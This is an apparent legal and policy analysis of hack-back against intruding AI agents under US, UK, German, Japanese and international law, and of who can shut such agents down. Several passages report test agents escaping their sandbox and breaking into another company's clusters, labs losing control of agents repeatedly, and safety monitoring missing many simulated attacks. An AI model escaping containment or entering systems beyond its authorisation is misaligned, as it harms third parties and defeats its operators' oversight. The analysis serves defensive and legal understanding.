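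The legality of scanning is less certain. A scanner sends a short request to each of a machine's ports, the numbered channels on which programs accept connections, and notes which ones answer. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia found that a scan had not impaired the target, and rejected the claim for damage. But Raghavan and colleagues warn that reconnaissance on a network over which the defender has no authority could violate the Act. A scan that only checks whether a port is open is hard to describe as entry, but one that also tries common passwords is an attempted break-in. An AI agent told to find out what is running on a machine may do both.

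A beacon is a hidden link or piece of code in a file that contacts the defender when someone opens the file elsewhere. It can report the machine's address, the time and some details of the device. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this counts as access. The thief took the file, as with a booby-trapped file, but the defender obtains information from a computer it has no right to enter. A link that only loads an image is easier to defend than a program that searches the machine for its owner's name. A beacon may reveal little about an AI agent's operator. The July agents worked in short-lived sandboxes and left stolen data on public web pages, so a beacon might have reported a rented machine that no longer existed, or the computer of a stranger who had found the file.

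A defender who logs in with the intruder's credentials still lacks permission, even though the password works and logging in seems milder than breaking in. The agents' storage account at Organization 1, for example, used a password or key that had already leaked online. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former executive whose associates had used a current employee's password to enter his old firm's database. An intruder who has stolen a password has even less right to share it than that employee had. The defender would be entering an innocent user's account, and would probably complete the offence by reading a file there.

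A defender might enter another machine only to delete its own stolen data. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued in a 2012 debate that victims may have some authority to follow their data onto another machine. The law professor Orin Kerr replied that authority comes from the owner of the computer, not the owner of the data. Kerr's reading fits the CFAA better, since the law protects computers against entry and makes no exception for people whose property is stored on them. Deletion can also destroy evidence, as wiping the agents' storage account would have done.

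Disabling the machine is the clearest violation. A flood of traffic can cause damage even if the defender never enters the machine. Intentional damage can carry up to ten years in prison for a first offence. Raghavan and colleagues consider liability under the CFAA almost certain. They add that an attack on one virtual machine in a cloud may affect the physical server it runs on, which other people also use.

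### When software takes the step

If an automated defender breaks into a machine, a court has to work out who was using the defender and what they intended, because a program cannot be prosecuted. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit wrote that the shopping assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by Mike Masnick in Techdirt in August 2026. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the judges noted that this word includes companies.

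If a head of security orders the defender to break into an attacker's server, the defender is, in Alston & Bird's view, an instrument, and the intent is that of the person who gave the order. A vaguer order, such as to trace the attacker by whatever means necessary, raises the question of whether a break-in was foreseeable. Taking care never to ask how the software gets its results does not protect the head of security, because under the doctrine of wilful blindness, US courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

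If a defender left the network against its owner's instructions, Alston & Bird think a prosecutor would find it hard to prove criminal intent, unless the owner had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly given the software too much access.

Raghavan and colleagues describe how a defender could act outside its own network by accident. An intruder takes over a server inside the victim's network. The defender constantly scans that network and treats the compromised server as another system to examine. Measures that the defender's owner approved in advance for use inside the network may then reach the rented computers the intruder is working from, which belong to somebody else. The owner can reduce this risk with firewall rules that let the defender's traffic leave the network only for named services. A written instruction to stay inside the network is useful evidence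 of the owner's intent, but it doesn't block traffic to outside systems.

The owner of a damaged machine may have an easier case than a prosecutor, at least in California. A state law, AB 316, generally prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding civil liability solely because the system acted on its own. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim.

Raghavan and colleagues think liability could fall on the network operator, the software's developer and the company that deployed it. Cooley suggests the Perplexity decision may give developers some protection. The decision would help a security company less if its defender entered somebody else's machine from the company's own servers. A contract between the security company and its customer can settle who pays, but it cannot authorise entry into a third party's machine.

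### Was OpenAI's intrusion itself an offence?

Intent is also the main difficulty in deciding whether OpenAI committed a crime when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit the same conduct by a human. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession attached if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

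Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge".

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a possible case against OpenAI under a clause on recklessly causing damage. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and set a capable model to work on exploiting flaws, in an environment with a link to the outside world, which a prosecutor could call reckless. But the clause applies only to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

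Cohen and colleagues also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers in 1988 and did more harm than he had intended. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a test network.

Each new incident makes it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer's knowledge that its agents sometimes get out would help a prosecutor argue wilful blindness, especially if the developer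 kept testing without fixing the cause. That knowledge is still different from intending the agents to enter another company's computers.

Two plaintiffs have sued OpenAI in civil court. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed suit on 29 September. The non-profit alleges that OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking law, and also cites AB 316. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

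California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. Under these claims, the state can argue that the attack was foreseeable without having to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. It wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major lab has.

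A victim that struck back could therefore be in a worse legal position than OpenAI, because it would have intended to enter the other machine. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The wording that Cohen and colleagues quote could cover a company's automated defender as well as a criminal's agent.

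### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills

Congress has considered giving victims more freedom. Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act with the Democrat Kyrsten Sinema in 2017, and again with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer in 2019. Neither bill got out of committee.

The bills would have exempted beacons from the CFAA if the code was originally on the defender's computer and an intruder took it. The exemption would not have covered code that destroyed data, impaired the essential functions of the attacker's computer or created a back door into it.

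They would also have created a defence against criminal charges for defenders who entered an attacker's computer. A defender could do so to establish who was responsible, to disrupt a continuing attack on its own network or to watch the attacker's behaviour to prevent future attacks. It could not destroy other people's data on the machine, recklessly cause injury or financial loss, or intentionally break into an intermediary's computer, meaning one the attacker had used but did not own. Victims of a mistaken strike could still have sued.

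Before taking such a measure, the defender would have had to notify the FBI-led National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force and wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice. The notice would have had to describe the breach, the intended target and the steps for preserving evidence and protecting intermediaries. The FBI would not have had to approve the plan. A separate pilot scheme would have let defenders ask for an advance review.

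Even if Congress had passed the bill, it would have done little for Hugging Face in July 2026. The Modal container and the storage account belonged to intermediaries, so the bill would not have let the company enter them. The company could have entered OpenAI's systems only if it had known they were the source, and by the time it learned this, OpenAI was shutting the agents down. Waiting for the FBI also conflicts with the argument that automated defence has to act within seconds. A software defender could send the notice at once, but it would still have to wait for the FBI to reply, even on a Saturday night.

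### Two private counter-strikes

In late 2009, attackers working from China broke into Google and stole some of its source code. *The New York Times* reported in January 2010 that Google's engineers had gained access to a computer in Taiwan they suspected was the source of the attack. There they found evidence of attacks on at least 33 other companies. Google shared its findings with US authorities, and it is not publicly known to have been prosecuted for accessing the computer.

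The Google case is the best-known example of a counter-strike that produced something useful. The engineers were collecting information and, as far as outsiders know, damaged nothing. They learned about other victims, which Google could not have discovered from its own logs. But the computer in Taiwan was only a stage in the attack, and entering it did not recover the source code. Google's engineers and contacts in Washington also make it a poor model for an ordinary firm, and an even poorer one for a firm whose software acts unattended.

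Blue Security, an Israeli company, tried to deter spammers without breaking into any machine. When its customers received junk email, its software sent complaints to the websites that the email advertised. The company had around half a million users, so the complaints could overwhelm a site. In May 2006 a spammer retaliated by threatening the users and flooding the company's website with traffic. Blue Security redirected its visitors to a blog, but the attack traffic followed the redirect and disrupted the blog's host, a third party that served many other customers. The company ended the service later that month.

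### The law in Britain and Germany

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is stricter than the CFAA in that a person can commit its section 1 offence without obtaining any information. Section 1 applies when a person causes a computer to perform a function with intent to secure unauthorised access to any program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised (HSF Kramer, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox*, 2026). A defender who tries an intruder's password may therefore commit the offence even if the login fails. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer or is reckless as to whether the act will impair it. Neither section contains an exception for victims.

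British law, like US law, requires a person's knowledge, which is difficult to apply to AI agents. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause harm should be an offence. Such an offence could also apply to a company that releases a badly controlled automated defender.

British security companies have campaigned for years for a legal defence for legitimate research. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. His statement did not change the law. The defence he described would help someone who discovers that a hospital's server is open to attack and tells the hospital, but not a company that enters the server to stop an attack coming from it.

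Sections 202a to 202c of Germany's Criminal Code make it a crime to gain unauthorised access to protected data, intercept data or prepare to do either, and sections 303a and 303b make it a crime to alter data or sabotage computers. German researchers have also asked for protection, and in November 2024 the justice ministry published a draft that would have exempted people who look for a flaw in order to report it, but the governing coalition collapsed that month. In August 2026, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper for the German Informatics Society (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), still recommended changes to the law.

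Unlike the CFAA, German criminal law has general rules on self-defence and necessity that could in principle justify a counter-strike, though they don't clearly permit one. Self-defence covers a necessary response to an unlawful attack only while the attack continues, so it would not cover breaking into a system a week later to recover stolen files. It justifies harm only to the attacker. If the machine belongs to an innocent host, the defender would have to rely on necessity, which requires weighing the harm prevented against the harm caused. It is also doubtful whether an agent that escaped from a test carries out an "attack" in the legal sense, since German lawyers usually take the term to mean human conduct.

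The defender also has to consider the law of the country where the other machine is. A German company that enters a server in Britain may commit an offence under British law even if a German court would accept its reasons. An automated defender following an agent from one cloud to another may be unable to determine which country it has entered.

### The argument over private hack-back

Supporters point out that the police are slow. An investigator may need help from several countries to obtain the contents of one server, and by then the intruder has usually moved on. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement, but the two companies themselves identified the agents by comparing records. Private companies often have better engineers and fresher evidence than the police, so making them wait can seem perverse.

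A private defender can sometimes get a court's permission to act against systems outside its own network. Microsoft has repeatedly obtained civil orders against criminal networks, and in September 2025 it used one to seize 338 websites that belonged to a password-stealing service. A judge checks the company's evidence before granting an order. Because getting one takes lawyers and preparation, an order is better suited to a criminal network that has operated for months than to an agent that arrived an hour ago. Until it gets an order, the defender depends on containing the agent and persuading the host to act.

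The second argument is deterrence. Criminals who risk losing their servers, or revealing where they are, may choose another victim or give up. This might work against an operator who pays for equipment and wants to stay hidden, but it is less likely to work when criminals use other people's machines, because someone else bears the loss. Deterrence also fails when the operator doesn't know that an attack is happening, as with the intrusion OpenAI had not noticed. The prospect of lawsuits may still make OpenAI and other labs more careful with their tests.

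Recovering data is the weakest of the three arguments for entering another machine, because a victim can delete a copy but cannot find out whether it was the only one. A better argument is that the defender may learn what the thief took and who else is affected, as Google did in Taiwan. But the host can often lawfully supply the same records if the victim asks.

Opponents worry most about harming the wrong party, since the attack may come through a compromised server that also runs a clinic's appointment system. Supporters reply that only companies with strong evidence should act, and only with precise tools. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills took that approach. But precise tools don't stop a defender from blaming the wrong party for an attack, even when it has found the right machine.

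A private strike can also ruin an investigation. Police may be watching the same server to identify its users, and a sudden intrusion warns those users and mixes the defender's traces with theirs. In court, a defendant could argue that the company planted or altered the evidence. Notifying the FBI would reduce the risk of disrupting an investigation in the United States, though the FBI does not know about every foreign investigation. In 2017, Admiral Michael Rogers, then director of the National Security Agency, was wary of proposals to allow private strikes and compared them to putting more gunfighters on the streets of the Wild West.

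The strongest case for changing the law is for simple beacons. They do not damage the other machine or let the defender explore it, and they do nothing until the intruder takes the file. Congress could allow them without allowing defenders to enter other systems, provided the beacon reported only an address and a time and the defender used the report to contact the host or the police. Their usefulness against AI agents is unproven. The case for letting companies enter or disable other people's machines is much weaker, and automation weakens it further, because one mistaken rule could send the same software into hundreds of machines before anyone noticed.

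## When may a government authorise action on someone else's systems?

Governments can lawfully do some things that a private defender may not. Police can enter a computer if a judge grants a warrant, and Japan and France have laws that let officials disable a machine involved in an attack. Since August 2026 the US government has been preparing to hire companies for such work. Officials must still approve the use of these powers, which takes time, and most of the powers are better suited to acting against criminal gangs or hostile states than against a laboratory's runaway test agents.

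### The August 2026 memorandum

The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 12 August 2026) orders a programme in which vetted American companies can break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. In a surveillance operation, a company enters a system without the owner's permission and tries to collect information unnoticed. In an "effects" operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys data or equipment.

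The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security each appoint a director. A company that signs a contract with one of the departments can gather reports of attacks from other businesses and public agencies and use them to propose operations. The directors must review every proposal, consult each other and give written approval before the company acts. They must also check that the operation won't conflict with the work of the military, the intelligence agencies, the State Department or the Treasury.

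The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone else could approve such an operation.

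A company that discovers its operation has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by hitting an American's computer, must stop and report this immediately. It must also carry out "minimization", which in US surveillance law means restricting what the government keeps and shares about Americans. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract. That sum would matter little to a large defence contractor, but it could deter the small specialist firms the White House also wants to attract.

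The memorandum left most of the practical detail to operating procedures due by 11 October. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* said that whether the effort succeeded would depend on the missing details. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the government was still looking for people to lead the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. The departments do not appear to have published any procedures since. Parts of the procedures must follow a classified annex, so the public may never see the full text.

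WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) treats the programme as a framework for contractors who support government operations, although news coverage often described it as permission to hack back. Cooper and Chertoff also expect most participants to be defence and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialise in offensive hacking. A victim such as Hugging Face would more likely hand its logs to one of these companies than take part itself. The memorandum gives victims no new legal protection for sharing logs, but they may still use any defence that was already lawful.

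The armed forces may also begin to let contractors carry out some cyber operations themselves. Contractors already supply hacking tools, but only uniformed personnel may use them on an adversary's systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). In June 2026 a Senate committee backed a pilot scheme to give contractors this role, as Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) reports.

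### The exemption from anti-hacking law

A president cannot change the CFAA by memorandum, and NPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes that this one leaves the anti-hacking laws unchanged. The programme relies instead on the Act's exemption for "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a US law enforcement or intelligence agency. The memorandum repeatedly requires federal control because a company that acts only on an agency's written direction can argue that the activity is the agency's own.

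According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has directly decided whether the exemption protects a private company. Agencies that disrupted criminal networks usually had a court's permission or worked with foreign partners, who acted on machines in their own countries. Judges therefore rarely had to interpret the exemption.

The companies have a reasonable case. Government agencies do much of their work through contractors, and the exemption would be far less useful if it covered only federal employees. But the text names agencies, not companies. It also requires the activity to be "lawfully authorized", which suggests that the agency needs legal authority beyond the exemption. Whether it needs a judge's approval probably depends on the operation. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026) emphasise in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* that an operation directed at an American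 needs any authorisation the law requires, "judicial or otherwise", before the directors approve it.

Even if the exemption applies, it covers only the CFAA. Cooper and Chertoff list what the memorandum leaves out, including state computer-crime laws, foreign law, lawsuits by third parties, insurance and whether the government will cover a company's losses. Contractors can share the federal government's immunity from state-law damages claims when they do what it has ordered, but under a recent Supreme Court decision involving the contractor Fluor, they do not have this protection for conduct that the government did not order or authorise. The doctrine that shields federal officers from state prosecution may not extend to companies. These American rules do not bind foreign courts, so an engineer who followed the US government's instructions exactly could still face arrest on a trip to the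 country where the server was.

These gaps matter most for a company that uses AI agents. Cooper and Chertoff argue that an agent that gets around its limits or its human supervisors is by definition acting outside government supervision. The company could then lose the exemption and its immunity from damages claims just when it most needs them. In its alert *License to Hack*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agents to make such overruns more likely, and warns that a company could forfeit its bond or face lawsuits "at machine speed".

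The duty to stop also depends on the company discovering that something has gone wrong, which took OpenAI more than a week in July. A participating company could reduce the risk by limiting agents to analysing data and drafting proposals while people carry out the operation, or by blocking agents from connecting to any address outside the approved target.

### Could the programme reach an intruding agent?

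The programme could not lawfully have been used against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A target must be a foreign group that commits computer-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests, and OpenAI is an American company with no criminal conviction. Even a foreign laboratory whose test agent escaped by accident would be a doubtful target, because its staff would not have intended a crime.

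A foreign gang's agent is a better fit, but gangs often work from rented or stolen machines in other countries. If the machine is in the United States or an American controls it, as with the container at Modal, the company can't treat it as just part of the gang's equipment. The directors would first need whatever authorisation the law requires, and a company that reached such a machine by mistake would have to stop.

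The defender also has to identify the attacker before anyone can approve the operation. Hugging Face's logs did not show who attacked it in July, so a contractor who read them could have proposed, in good faith, an operation against an uninvolved foreign gang.

Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a foreign group is not part of a government, or wholly run by one, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Cooper and Chertoff think the drafters had in mind criminals who work for a state through links that are hard to prove. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, notes that criminal hackers in Russia are hard to separate from the government. The assumption makes doubts about state control easier to resolve, but it doesn't help establish that an unknown intruder is foreign or a criminal. It may also endanger companies. Steptoe's *Private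 Sector Hackers* warns that operations against criminals could provoke attacks by the states that work with them.

Written approval is also slow compared with an attack like July's. In the hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, a contractor would have had to identify a target and write a proposal, and two officials would have had to consult other departments and sign. The White House wants the programme to use standard templates and automation, which could shorten the paperwork, but someone would still have to read each proposal for the approval to be meaningful.

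The directors might get around this by approving an operation in advance. The memorandum doesn't specify how much a single proposal may cover, so a proposal could perhaps list a known gang's servers and let software disable them when the gang next attacks. That could work against a group investigators have watched for months, but not against an intruder nobody has seen before, and the list would go out of date as the gang moved to new machines. The programme is therefore better suited to planned campaigns than to stopping an attack in progress.

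### Court orders and remote clean-ups

Police had ways to act on other people's computers long before the memorandum. Until 2016, a United States judge's warrant for a remote search could generally cover only computers in the judge's own district, which was impractical for malware spread across the country. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one judge authorise remote access if someone has hacked and damaged computers in five or more districts, or has used technical means to hide where a computer is.

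The FBI used such warrants in 2024 to remove PlugX, a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. According to the Justice Department, the Chinese government had paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop this version. The malware spread through USB drives, and infected machines contacted the same control server for instructions. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired that server's internet address for $7. Tens of thousands of infected machines around the world then contacted Sekoia every day.

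PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which Sekoia could have tried sending to all these machines. But the computers belonged to other people, and Sekoia doubted that it had the authority to do this, so it left the decision to the authorities in each country. French prosecutors announced a clean-up in July 2024, and in August a federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants to the FBI. The FBI had tested the command to make sure that it removed the malware without affecting anything else on the computer or collecting its contents. By the time the last warrant expired in January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States. It then informed the owners through their internet providers.

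The PlugX operation shows that a government can act on thousands of innocent people's machines without obvious harm. But it had advantages that a defender facing an AI agent would lack. The malware did not adapt, the command's effect was known beforehand, and there was time to test it, as eleven months passed between Sekoia's purchase and the first American warrant. A judge can approve an urgent warrant by telephone, but the FBI would still need to know which machine to enter and what to do there.

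Deleting an agent's tools from a host may also achieve little if the model runs somewhere else, as it did in July. A clean-up does not close the flaw that let the intruder in. When the FBI removed hackers' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, it did not install the missing security updates, so the owners still had to do that themselves.

The main advantage of a warrant is that a judge who does not work for the investigating agency examines the plan. In the August programme, the people who approve an operation belong to the departments that run it. A judge may not understand the technical details either, but the FBI has to write them down and swear to them. But an American warrant does not authorise the FBI to clean computers in France, which is one reason each country dealt with its own PlugX infections.

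### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has gone further than the United States in writing such powers into statute. Its parliament passed active cyber defence legislation on 16 May 2025. Specially designated police officers may enter and neutralise a computer involved in an attack if the need is urgent and leaving the computer alone could cause serious harm to people or property. Against an especially sophisticated and organised attack from abroad, the prime minister can order the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, to act with the police. The legislation gives private companies no right to strike back. Operators of critical infrastructure must report intrusions to the government.

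An independent commission must approve a measure in advance. If there is no time, the officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister before acting on a machine that may be abroad. To find such machines, the government may collect data such as addresses and commands from certain international internet traffic, but not the content of people's messages.

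The powers take effect in stages. The power to enter and neutralise computers had to take effect within 18 months of the law's promulgation on 23 May 2025, and the government reportedly chose 1 October 2026. The power to collect traffic data does not have to take effect until November 2027.

The Japanese police power depends on the danger and on the machine's role in the attack. It does not require the police to show that a foreign criminal group is responsible, so it could apply to an escaped test agent. That suits a defender that cannot tell which kind of agent it faces. The urgent procedure also suits fast attacks better than the American requirement for prior written approval. But it protects the host less. If officers disabled an innocent company's server, the commission would learn of it only afterwards.

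France and the Netherlands have had comparable powers for years. A French law of December 2013 lets state services enter the systems an attack comes from to study the attack and neutralise its effects. The attack must threaten the country's military or economic strength, its security or its capacity to survive, and the prime minister sets the conditions. In the Netherlands, a law in force since 2019 lets police hack into a suspect's computer when they investigate serious crimes. Once an investigating judge has authorised the hack, they can copy data or make it inaccessible. The French power is closer to Japan's because it is meant for defence during an attack rather than for criminal investigation. Neither law extends these powers to a company's automated defender.

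### What international law asks of states

A national law can authorise an official to enter a server abroad, but it cannot replace the consent of the country where the server is. There is little difficulty if that country agrees. Otherwise, the entry may violate its sovereignty, and the state that ordered the entry needs a justification. The most widely used statement of the rules is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

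One possible justification is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act. The victim state must first attribute the attack to another state. A state is responsible for its own agencies, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operations, and found that funding and training the Contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for all their abuses. A government that merely tolerates a criminal gang is therefore not automatically responsible for what the gang does.

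By the same standard, the fact that OpenAI is an American company did not make its intrusion an act of the United States. If its agents had broken into a Japanese hospital, Japan could not have taken countermeasures against the United States on that ground alone, but it could have asked the American government to have them stopped.

Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and must aim to make the responsible state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. They may not involve the use of force, and their effects should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must normally call on the responsible state to stop and give notice of the countermeasures it plans, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasures must end once the responsible state has stopped and repaired the harm. Temporarily blocking a control server might meet these conditions,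 but wiping it probably would not. Only states have the right to take countermeasures, so a private company cannot invoke it for its own automated defender.

Necessity is the other main justification, and it doesn't require the victim to prove who was behind the attack. A state may rely on it only if nothing else would protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The action must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state, and a state that contributed to the emergency may not rely on necessity. The experts who advised the Japanese government before it drafted its law considered necessity more practical than countermeasures, partly because attribution is difficult.

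Necessity could justify disabling a foreign server that is about to shut down a power grid. It would rarely justify entering a machine to stop the theft of data, and it does not apply if phoning the host would have worked. In July, Modal itself could lock the agents out of the container, so no state could have claimed that breaking in was the only way to stop them.

States also have duties when private people attack from their territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If this applies to computers, a government that learns of an attacking agent on its territory must take reasonable steps to stop it, but does not have to monitor every data centre. The knowledge requirement matters in a case like OpenAI's, where the operator itself did not know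 at first. If the government still did nothing after a warning from the victim's government, its inaction would be harder to excuse and might justify countermeasures, even though the attack was private.

Governments broadly agree that international law applies to computer operations, but they disagree about several of these rules.

| Disputed point | One position | Another position |
| --- | --- | --- |
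| Does entering a computer abroad violate sovereignty? | France says that any unauthorised penetration of its systems may do so | Britain does not accept a separate rule of sovereignty that forbids it |
| Must a state stop harmful computer activity on its territory? | Germany, Japan and the Netherlands treat this as a legal duty | Britain and Israel doubt that state practice has made it a binding rule for computers |
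| Must a state give notice before a countermeasure? | The 2001 articles generally require it, except in urgent cases | Britain rejects a general duty to warn, since a warning could expose secret capabilities |
| May other states help with countermeasures? | Estonia says that they may | France said in 2019 that only the injured state may act |

The American programme may run into these rules sooner than its domestic critics expect. The directors can approve an operation more easily under American rules if they assume that a criminal group has no link to a foreign government. But if the group has no such link, there may be no responsible state against which the United States could take a countermeasure. It would then have to rely on the consent of the country where the server is, that country's breach of its own duties, a plea of necessity, or the British view that entry alone breaks no rule.

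The memorandum requires federal control of a company's operation. That control strengthens the argument that the operation falls under the CFAA exemption, but it also makes the operation an act of the United States under international law. If a company following federal instructions wiped a Brazilian hospital's server by mistake, Brazil could hold the US government responsible as well as the company.

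## Who can shut down the intruding agent?

The organisation that runs an intruding agent can switch it off without the legal justification a government needs to break into a foreign server. The companies that supply the agent's model or machines can usually shut it down too, under their contracts. A victim that is not allowed to interfere with the agent can still try to persuade the operator or a supplier to act.

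A victim acting alone can only cut off the agent's access. Hugging Face did this on 13 July 2026, but OpenAI kept running the model behind the attack for days afterwards, and its agents might have broken into another company. Shutting down the agent would also have protected any later victims.

An agent consists of a model that chooses each step, a controlling program that carries out the steps, and the accounts and machines they both depend on. If the model provider closes the operator's account, the controlling program receives no more steps until the operator connects it to another model. If a cloud company switches off the rented machine the program runs on, the program stops, but the operator can restart it elsewhere from saved notes. The operator could shut down the whole agent at once, but a criminal operator would not want to.

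### Whom a victim can ask

| Party | What it can stop | How a victim reaches it | What may carry on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Every run of the agent | Directly, once the victim knows who it is | Programs the agent left on other machines |
| Model provider | The accounts through which the agent uses the model | Its abuse or security team, if the victim can tell which model it is | The controlling program, with another model |
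| Cloud host | A rented machine or storage account | The abuse contact in the public registers of internet addresses | The agent, if it runs somewhere else |
| Domain registrar | A web name that the agent uses for instructions or stolen data | The abuse contact that registrars must publish | Connections that use a numerical address |
| Court | Whatever it orders a company within its jurisdiction to stop | A lawyer | Machines and companies abroad |
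| Government | Machines it may seize or disable, and companies it may give orders to | The police or the national cyber agency | Machines in countries that refuse to help |

In July, Modal could lock the agents out of the hijacked container but could not stop them, because they ran at OpenAI. A registrar would not have helped, because the agents used well-known public services, and suspending the domain name of one of those services would have cut off all its other users. Registrars are more useful against a control server that a criminal has set up for an attack. Since 2024, their contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, have required them to act on well-supported reports of malware and phishing.

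A host can more easily decide whether to believe a complaint from a stranger if it gives the internet address, the exact times with the time zone and the relevant log entries. The victim should also ask the host to copy any files before deleting them. OpenAI arranged to preserve the agents' public files at Organization 1 before removing them. An automated defender can send a complaint within seconds of detecting an intrusion, but many companies won't read a complaint sent over the weekend until Monday.

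### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a group that it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had attacked about thirty organisations, including technology and financial companies, government bodies and critical infrastructure, though Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. When Anthropic published the case that November, it said it had spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations.

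Asking this operator to stop would have been pointless, so the model provider, Anthropic, was best placed to act. It could also see the group working across all thirty organisations' networks, while each victim could see only the activity on its own.

Ten days is much longer than the 13 hours in which the July agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters, and some targets may have remained exposed while Anthropic was still finding accounts. After the accounts were closed, the group still had its staff, its controlling software and whatever it had stolen, and it could try again under new names or with another company's model. Attackers already divide their work among several models, as they did in the attacks on Mexican government bodies and water utilities. Each provider then sees only part of the attack, and if one closes the attackers' accounts, they can move that work to another.

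### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

OpenAI's shutdown began on 20 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and took nine days. It covered more than the ExploitGym tests. On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped. By then they had also locked down its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July the company ended all training and inference (running a model to produce output) for the main model and models derived from it. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. On 29 July it shut down the version it had missed, which had been receiving little traffic.

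Stopping the tests ended the agents running in them. The later steps dealt with the model, which OpenAI's researchers could otherwise have used to start new agents that behaved the same way. When an operator says it has shut down an agent, the victim should therefore ask whether the operator has stopped one run, every run, or the model itself.

Hugging Face could not have brought the shutdown forward much by complaining, because neither company knew whose agents they were until 20 July. OpenAI now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such a procedure can stop only what the monitoring detects. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every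 run.

### When there is no provider to call

The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are especially worried about attackers who run such a model on private machines, where neither a model provider nor a cloud host can intervene.

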